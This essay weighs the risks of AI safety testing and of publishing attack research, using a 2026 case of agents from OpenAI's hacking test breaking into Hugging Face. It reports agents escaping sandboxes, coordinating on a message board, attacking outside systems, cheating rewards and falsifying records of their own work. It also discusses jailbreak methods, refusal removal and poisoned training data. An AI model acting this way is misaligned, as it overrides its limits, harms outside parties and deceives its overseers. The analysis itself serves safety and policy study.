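In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. The test was ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other. According to OpenAI's *The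 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company left off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to find out what the models could do and what safeguards they would need.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They had already worked out which code to submit, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI's account puts more weight on a search for solutions. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the agents had obtained the code, so they gained nothing from the attack.

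Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which they analysed largely with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact their report, though they say any redactions important to their conclusions are marked. Information about what happened before and after those dates comes mostly from OpenAI.

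According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private data into public datasets. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud computing company Modal, and used someone's account at another company to store material for the attack. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research network, where agents had gained administrator access, but its products and customers' data were unaffected.

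OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity crashed an internal service on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were on the internet again the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

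California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations, not court findings, and the two sides disagree about some of the facts. The state says OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, while OpenAI says its own security alert on July 19 led it to make the connection.

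*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance. The state wants a court order, the return of money people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

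Other developers have the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. But this doesn't make OpenAI's tests any less risky for outsiders, since each break-in does its own damage.

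### Was the alternative an untested model or a safer test?

The main argument for such tests is that developers who don't know what their model can do may release it with the wrong safeguards. A released model can reach millions of people, including some who want to use it for hacking. Preventing even one serious criminal attack could easily outweigh the damage to Hugging Face.

This is a good argument for testing in general, but it doesn't fit the July case very well. OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model that did most of the damage, so it wasn't choosing between testing that model and releasing it untested. OpenAI also offered the other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers with safeguards in place. The tests could still have taught the company something useful about later models.

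Customers' versions also have protections that the agents in the test lacked. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its standard instructions and software for customers could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside its task. Even with these protections, release could lead to about as many break-ins as the test if customers ran 100 times as many agents. But customers probably seldom give an agent an impossible hacking task and an enormous amount of time, so the real number would probably be lower.

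It is better to compare the test with the same test under tighter control, just as a team should compare publishing a tool with sharing it privately. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, but didn't use it on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If so, nearly all the harm to Hugging Face counts as added risk, because OpenAI could have learned much the same things without that harm.

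The claim about the monitors relies partly on hindsight, since OpenAI improved them after studying the attack. The monitors it had in early July might have missed more. But its staff didn't need better monitors to act on what they saw in May or on the alert in June. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a similar criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois. Alabi thinks OpenAI relied too much on its initial assessment and should have reconsidered whether to continue each time the agents acquired a new ability.

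Tighter control can also make evaluations less accurate. The agents needed to install software for some tasks, and a sandbox that prevents this may make a model look less capable than it is. Tighter control can't remove all the risk either. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. So a developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

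### The total risk from testing, and who agreed to it

A limit on total risk would cover all of a company's tests together. Suppose each round of testing has a 2% chance of harming an outsider, and a company runs 50 rounds a year. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such accident is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

A rule that allowed up to 2% per round would approve every one of them.

Nobody can calculate the real figure from the 80 losses of control that California alleges without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how often outsiders were harmed. But if the limit were, say, one break-in at an outside organisation every ten years, the attack on Hugging Face would have reached it, and any of the other attacks in the complaint would then have exceeded it.

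Even a test that reduces total risk can be unfair to the people it harms. Suppose a test does $1 million of damage to one company and prevents $10 million of damage to everyone else. The public is $9 million better off overall, but the company has lost $1 million without agreeing to take part. California argues in its complaint that people who rely on computers shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

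Making developers pay for the damage would answer part of this objection and give them a better reason to be careful. If $200,000 of monitoring would prevent the $1 million of damage, a developer that doesn't have to pay for it saves money by leaving the monitors off. But no company could pay for a large enough disaster, and compensation isn't the same as asking people beforehand.

### Making models dangerous in order to study them

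Some researchers make models misaligned on purpose, giving them goals or habits that their developers don't want. They often call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Researchers make them mainly because they can't tell whether a method for detecting bad behaviour works if they only try it on models they believe behave well.

A recent example from Anthropic is *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026). The researchers told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make another model misaligned. Claude practised against the screen and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play. The result is useful because a developer that trusted such a screen completely could train a misaligned model without noticing.

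Using a small research model as the target was a sensible precaution, since a small model can do little harm even if it escapes. The training data is more worrying, because someone could try to secretly add it to a much larger model's training data. Researchers also have to keep records of such experiments out of later training data, or future models might learn from them how to get past a screen. These risks seem fairly easy to control while the work stays inside a laboratory. Without the work, developers might not find out about the weakness until someone exploited it.

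The added risk depends heavily on what attackers could make themselves. OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible while preparing to publish the ordinary version. After the release, stealing the harmful version would have saved an attacker the cost of retraining, but a rich attacker could have done similar retraining anyway. If a model's weights are private, stealing a harmful version would give attackers something they couldn't otherwise get. A developer needs much stronger security for such a version, as a laboratory does for a pathogen that doesn't exist in nature.

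Researchers can also make a misaligned model by accident. OpenAI trained its internal research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of the training tasks were broken or impossible, and agents were sometimes rewarded when they cheated, which reinforced the cheating. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the model. The company has since stopped using the model and moved its weights to restricted storage.

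The tests left dangerous material behind. On July 19, agents from an OpenAI model that hadn't taken part in the attack on Hugging Face found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the research network. The new agents used these to regain administrator access. A developer that stops a dangerous test therefore has to remove what it left behind before running another.

### When a good result makes people less careful

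A test can cause harm even if nothing goes wrong while it runs. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and each dangerous model does 100 units of harm if its developer releases it without safeguards. Safeguards prevent 80% of that harm. A test catches 60% of the dangerous models and never flags a safe one.

A careless developer that releases every model without safeguards causes 10 units of expected harm per model. If it instead runs the test and adds safeguards whenever a model fails, the expected harm falls to 5.2 units. A careful developer that puts safeguards on every model causes only 2 units. If it instead uses the test to decide which models need safeguards, its expected harm more than doubles, to 5.2 units.

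Testing lets the careful developer avoid unnecessary safeguards, which may be worthwhile if the test misses very few dangerous models. But the developer should count any safeguards it drops as part of the risk of testing. This is easy to overlook because people usually assume a test can only add information.

ExploitGym shows how a score can mislead in this way. Before the attack, 198 of its 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect hacker would score only 78%. A developer that planned to add safeguards at a score of 80% would then never add them, however dangerous its models became.

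A model may also falsify the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to alter the records of their own work, and that about 7% of the transcripts examined contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different records. Still, a developer that relies on transcripts to show that a model behaved well needs to be sure the model can't edit them.

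The sandbox also gave false assurance. OpenAI had tested it before the attack and repaired the known weaknesses in early July. Those repairs led OpenAI to resume its tests, but the agents needed only a day to find another way out.

### What OpenAI changed after the attack

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on July 20. Axios reported in August that the company had also paused some of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

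In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any major training run of this kind. Training would then get the sort of review that companies have usually kept for releases. This makes sense after what happened in July, since the model that caused most of the damage was never going to be released.

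OpenAI also moved its training and tests into offline environments and used its strongest models to look for ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the models found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Finding such weaknesses in a deliberate search is better than finding them during another test, but the search also tests dangerous abilities and needs the same precautions.

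In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's overall approach to research, internal use and public release. OpenAI acknowledged that sandboxes alone couldn't contain highly capable models and said it now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic detection is probably the more important change, because in July the agents were on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

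Outsiders will be able to check some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin assessing the company's models and safeguards from the inside. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

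## When does publishing attacks, interpretability tools or safety research add risk?

Researchers who publish attacks on AI models usually defend the decision with two claims. The first is that attackers already have something similar or soon will, so publication adds little risk. The second is that publication helps defenders more than attackers, so it reduces risk overall.

Both claims come from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program typically tells the program's maker, waits for a fix and then tells the public. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces how AI researchers adopted these claims. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model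 and published it to show that holding it back was futile. One of them pointed out that secrecy about a software flaw often lasts only about a month. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model built to write fake news, arguing that defenders needed to study what a malicious person could do.

### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain more

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a technique but not to discover it.

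Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers. Ten could work out a technique themselves, 60 could use it only if someone published it with working code, and 30 couldn't use it at all. Publishing the technique with code adds 60 capable attackers. If only 15 of those 60 can write the code themselves, publishing the idea without the code adds 15. That number may rise later, because a published idea often leads someone else to write an easy tool.

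Defenders also need to be able to use what they learn, and a repair must exist and be easy to distribute. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and deliver it over the internet. Locks are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped defenders even less, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

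Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble locks more than software, because AI can exploit social habits that nobody can patch. For example, people recognise each other by voice, and criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Detectors may help, but attackers can work around them. If someone discarded the Grover articles that a detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless defenders retrained the detector on those.

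They tentatively concluded that publication in AI would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from examples rather than counting outcomes, and deliberately left out the other benefits of open science.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals, fit the comparison with software better than voice imitation does, at least for hosted models, because the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once. Nobody can do that for a model with open weights, so a published attack on one is more like the master key.

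Even in a hosted model, a flaw gets fixed only if the developer acts on the report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Developers listen, but they dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. A researcher whose private report doesn't lead to a fix has a stronger case for publishing, since publicity may be the only way to get one.

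Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish a technique should consider the chance that attackers would discover it themselves, but ignore the chance that another research group will publish it. Researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups have the same result and each publishes because it is sure another will, all ten publish, even if they would all have preferred that nobody did.

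This is good advice for a conference or a funder that sets rules for everyone, but a single group still has to consider what its own decision would change.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Computer security has data on the claim that someone else would find a flaw anyway. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 serious flaws in four open-source projects and found that 340 of them, or 12.7%, had each been reported by two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android operating system and 3.5% for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic.

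*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, found much lower rates. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the records of a private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY. The records covered more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are programs that attack a software flaw before the software's maker has released a fix. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.8% of the flaws the group was holding.

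| Flaws | What counts as finding one again | Within three months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A second party reports it to the maker | 9.5% | about 11% |
| Android | A second party reports it to the maker | 20.2% | about 22% |
| BUSBY's collection | An outsider discloses it publicly | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The two studies differ partly because they looked at different flaws. BUSBY's developers wanted flaws that they could exploit, while Chrome's and Android's records include whatever anyone reported. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people looking for flaws to exploit also use different techniques. Automated testing, for example, tends to find different flaws from those an expert finds by reading code. Easy flaws are probably rediscovered more often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its most severe flaws had a rediscovery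 rate of 16.9%, compared with 28.1% for the next level down.

The studies also differed in what they counted. Herr and colleagues counted any case in which two parties reported the same flaw, including reports from a company's own staff. Ablon and Bogart counted only cases in which a privately held flaw became public. Their sample was small, and the yearly rate varied a lot.

Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government secrecy are most concerned with a slightly different question from how often zero-days become public. Official records also miss some public discoveries. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Both rates therefore probably underestimate how often somebody else knows about a flaw.

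Herr and colleagues also had to correct their first version, from July 2017, which counted some duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically. That version also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to one-third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped that calculation in October because no public research showed what the government's flaws were like.

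Even the higher rates support telling the maker privately much more than they support publishing a flaw immediately. A month after the first report of a serious Android flaw, nobody else had reported it in about 86% of cases. Publishing one of those flaws before a repair was ready would have told most attackers about a flaw they probably didn't know. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out that a report's value depends on how likely an attacker is to find the flaw before the maker does. Its study of Firefox and Chromium, the project behind Chrome, found that discovering and patching flaws made it harder for attackers to find them.

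The risk grows the longer a flaw stays secret, because the small chance each year that someone else finds it adds up. Over the 14 years of BUSBY's records, about 40% of its flaws became public. Ablon and Bogart present both sides of the argument about whether governments should stockpile flaws. If others rarely find the same flaw, disclosing it protects people only modestly, but the consequences can be severe if an adversary does find it.

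These figures describe flaws that people mostly found before language models could help. AI may raise the rates considerably, since many people can now use the same model to search the same code. Anthropic accounted for this in the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in 2026. The company aims to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix those that other models can find.

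### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, but they didn't say publicly which algorithms were affected or whether they had found the same weaknesses. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

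Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, which is strong evidence that a third could too. The usual argument is that publishing the methods would then add little risk, but a third discovery may take a while, and defenders need that time. The new algorithms that governments recommend rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, but organisations have to replace the old ones in a vast number of systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

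Suppose there is an 80% chance per year that someone hostile finds a weakness independently. Over seven months the chance is about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance that the replacement is finished first. Publishing the method would reduce that 39% to almost nothing. If the yearly chance is only 20%, secrecy for seven months succeeds 88% of the time. But many organisations will take longer than the two companies, and over five years even a 20% yearly chance becomes a 67% chance of discovery. Secrecy is useful here only if people use the time to replace the old algorithms.

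Announcing that the weaknesses exist also helps attackers a little, because they now know that the search is worthwhile. The companies narrowed that search by saying that the newer standards were unaffected. But without a warning, few organisations would have hurried to replace cryptography that seemed to work, so the announcement probably helped defenders more.

The companies defended the research itself by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is a reason to look for weaknesses, but not a reason to publish the methods. Withholding the methods makes sense only if it slows adversaries down, which it can do even if they eventually make the same discoveries.

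Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world was still choosing its new algorithms. Publishing the attack on HAWK was safe because nobody depended on HAWK yet, and it hardly mattered that other researchers could presumably have found the attack too.

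### How researchers justified three releases

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues published an automated way to generate jailbreaks. They argued that the technique was simple, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any dedicated team would have discovered it. They thought the added harm was small for the time being because people were already sharing handmade jailbreaks. They also told the major developers about the attack before publishing.

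The qualifier "for the time being" weakens this argument. Zou and colleagues expected the danger to grow as models began to act on their own, and the published attack would still be available then. But chatbots in 2023 could do little damage, so it was a good time for developers to learn that their safeguards were fragile.

Other researchers adopted the attack as a standard test for new defences. Three of the paper's authors later founded Gray Swan, a company that tests models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now publishes models' scores but keeps the test items private so that developers don't end up training on them. In November 2026, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past the chemical weapons safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Even at 1.4%, someone who made a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about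 76% of the time, if the attempts were independent. Safeguards have improved since 2023, but it is hard to know how much publishing attacks contributed.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one internal feature, which someone with the weights could disable. They acknowledged that the finding made a model's safeguards slightly easier to remove, but argued that it didn't substantially change the risk of open models, because people could already remove the safeguards by retraining.

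That was true of people who knew how to retrain a model. The new method was cheaper and simpler, so it helped the people in the middle of Shevlane and Dafoe's range. Hobbyists soon published many open models with their refusals removed, which they called "abliterated", and anyone could download one without understanding the research. The paper therefore probably added more risk than a comparison of what was technically possible would suggest. It did give developers an important finding, that refusal training gives open models very little protection, but they couldn't use it to repair the models they had already released.

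Li and colleagues argued for publishing their questions on hazardous knowledge partly because the work offered a way to remove such knowledge from models. That benefit has turned out to be smaller than it first seemed. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that a little further training could restore most of what the method had removed. The method can still help protect a hosted model, because users can't retrain it freely. For open weights it prevents much less misuse, so there is less benefit to weigh against whatever the questions taught attackers. The questions remain useful for measuring what models know, and they helped Łucki and colleagues discover the problem.

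### Grading jailbreaks by what they add

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to decide which software flaws to repair first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar system for jailbreaks. It grades them by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

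Anthropic published a draft scale of its own in 2026, and it shows how such grading can work in detail. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The combined score gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the attacker gains no capability, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0.

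The last measure is how easily attackers could get the jailbreak, so publishing one can make it more severe. A technique that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores 0 on this measure, while a public one gets the full score. Before publishing, a researcher could grade the jailbreak both as confidential and as public and compare the results.

The first measure is marginal, and its baseline changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell when it became public in December 2021 would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

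That answer is right for Log4Shell, since defenders have had years to repair it, but it would be wrong if the baseline had moved only because other models had become dangerous. Suppose five companies' models can all give expert help with an attack that nobody can yet defend against, and each has a known jailbreak. Measured against the other four, each jailbreak adds nothing and gets a 0. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this, because assessors can't lower a level but can raise it when they think the score underestimates the real risk, or when several jailbreaks are worse together.

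Some models are much easier to jailbreak than others. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models' safeguards, measured what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A new jailbreak for Fable 5 would give little extra help to an attacker who could do the same task with Grok 4.5, but it could help a great deal with a task that only Fable 5 can do.

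### When safety research makes AI more capable

Safety research can also add risk without helping any attacker, if it speeds up AI development and leaves less time to prepare. *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) discusses this risk. A better understanding of how models work can suggest ways to build stronger ones. One plausible example is H3, a language model architecture from 2022, whose designers tested it on small tasks based on a mechanism that interpretability researchers at Anthropic had described.

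Hobbhahn and Chan see no general answer, because it depends on how much a particular result helps safety compared with capabilities. They recommend publishing most work widely but first showing results that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people. This is sensible, but it requires researchers to predict who will find their work useful, and the Anthropic researchers could hardly have foreseen H3.

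Any one paper probably makes very little difference to the pace of AI, but the effects could accumulate, as in baseline drift. If a hundred papers each brought dangerous systems forward by three days, and the effects added up, the total would be about ten months. A researcher who considered only their own three days would publish every time. The benefits accumulate too, so the right comparison is between the papers' combined contribution to safety and the value of the ten months lost.

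The most disputed case is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a step towards making models do what people want, but it also made models much better products. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

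Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought its effect on the speed of AI development was fairly small, since companies would have found other ways to make models useful. He also argued that holding such methods back would mostly have hidden what models could do, so progress might have been slower at first but more sudden once people realised how capable the models were. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the effect on investment had been much larger, because human feedback had helped make ChatGPT a success.

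They disagree mainly about what would have happened without the research. If companies would have found a substitute within a few months, the research brought ChatGPT forward by only those months. If useful chatbots would otherwise have taken years, it may have started the investment boom early. Simpler methods, such as training on examples of good answers, already existed and would probably have worked fairly well, which supports Christiano's view. But it is much easier to imagine a substitute after seeing a successful product, and timing can matter a lot when companies are racing.

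Researchers can check whether a measure of safety is actually a measure of capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined many models' results on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score, then compared that score with the models' results on safety tests. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the safety score rose exactly in step with general ability.

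Small choices in measurement could matter a great deal. Two ways of checking whether a model is appropriately confident gave correlations with capability of about 0.95 and 0.2. Safety scores on the hazardous knowledge questions from Li and colleagues had a strongly negative correlation with capability, because more capable models know more about weapons.

If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, developers will improve it without help from safety researchers. Work aimed at such a score may add little safety, and it may add capability. But a high correlation across models doesn't prove that a particular technique makes models more capable. A technique might make models more truthful without improving their other abilities, and researchers would have to test for that separately. Research that lowers a model's score on questions about weapons while leaving its general ability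 intact is much less likely to add capability.

### Moonshot's choice

The Chinese developer Moonshot deliberately accepted a lower score on a hacking test when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The score fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

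A developer that considered only what its rivals offered could have argued against this. Attackers already had other capable models, so cutting the score would make Moonshot's model less useful to legitimate security testers while preventing little misuse. But those models weren't perfect substitutes, because the strongest were hosted with safeguards, while Moonshot was about to publish its weights. By December 3, its model led the open-weight models on an index of general ability, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Many attackers would probably have chosen it, and later developers will compare their models with it.

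Removing material from the training data is also harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Someone who disables refusals in an open model can use whatever it learned in training, but would have to train it further on anything that was left out. A well-funded attacker could still do that, or use the considerable ability that the model still has.

The size of the reduction depends on the baseline. The model scores 9.5 points lower than the version Moonshot could have released and fails twice as many of the test's tasks, but it scores 48 points higher than its predecessor, which scored 33%.

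## How do AI companies use their competitors as the baseline?

Moonshot could have pointed to its rivals' models and left the hacking material in. Several of the largest AI companies have written that kind of comparison into their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, looked at the thirteen frameworks that companies and laboratories had published by October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication.

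OpenAI and Anthropic could use a comparison with competitors to justify weaker safeguards than they had promised. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used it at an earlier stage, when deciding whether a model was dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The other five companies made this comparison as follows in October 2025.

| Company | Baseline | What the comparison could change |
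|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | How strong OpenAI's own safeguards must be |
| Google DeepMind | Public models of similar ability with weaker security | How well the company protects a model's weights from theft |
| Meta | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model reaches the critical threshold |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
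| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model crosses a threshold |

Of the companies' tests, Meta's was the easiest to pass when competitors had similar models. A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without it. If two models could each help a terrorist finish a biological weapon, Meta's rule, read literally, puts neither over the threshold, because the attack could go ahead with the other. By the same reasoning, neither gunman in Parfit's example would be guilty. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the rule, and the company may have read it less literally. They also point out that Meta weighed the benefits of releasing models below the threshold. If Meta released a model with light safeguards because of its benefits, other companies could use that model as a reason to lower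 their own safeguards.

Microsoft's baseline is easier to defend, because open-weight models are permanent, whereas a competitor might strengthen the safeguards on a hosted model next week.

Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, didn't mention competitors. The February 2025 version said that adopting its safety protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company dropped that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower one about security. The narrower line seems fairly reasonable, since a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is easier to get. But it gives every company a reason to wait for the others. Google DeepMind thinks its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field applies them.

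### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets out the most detailed conditions. The company must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards, but only if it:

- judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's
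- shares information to support that claim

OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom, in which companies keep lowering their safeguards because their competitors have.

Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and 200 would-be attackers use each one. At four of the companies, 1% of attackers get past the safeguards, while at the fifth, 40% do. The expected number of successes is 88, of which 80 come from the fifth company. The four careful companies then weaken their safeguards one after another, until 39% of attackers get past them at each company, which is still slightly more protective than the fifth.

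| Careful companies that have lowered their safeguards | Expected successes | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | |
| 1 | 164 | 86% |
| 2 | 240 | 46% |
| 3 | 316 | 32% |
| 4 | 392 | 24% |

Every company adds the same 76 successes, but the percentage increase shrinks as the total grows. A company that considered any increase under 25% too small to be "meaningful" would refuse to go first but agree to go last. The third condition therefore stops a company from becoming the worst in the industry but still allows the whole industry to become nearly as bad as its worst member.

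The example assumes that attackers stay with the model they already use. If all 1,000 knew about the fifth company's model and could easily switch to it, the expected number of successes would be 400 whether or not the other four lowered their safeguards. OpenAI's reasoning would then be right, and stricter safeguards would only cost it money. The decision to lower safeguards therefore depends on what attackers know and do, which a company can observe only among its own users.

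OpenAI may change or remove the clause, since Axios reported in 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Judging a rival's safeguards

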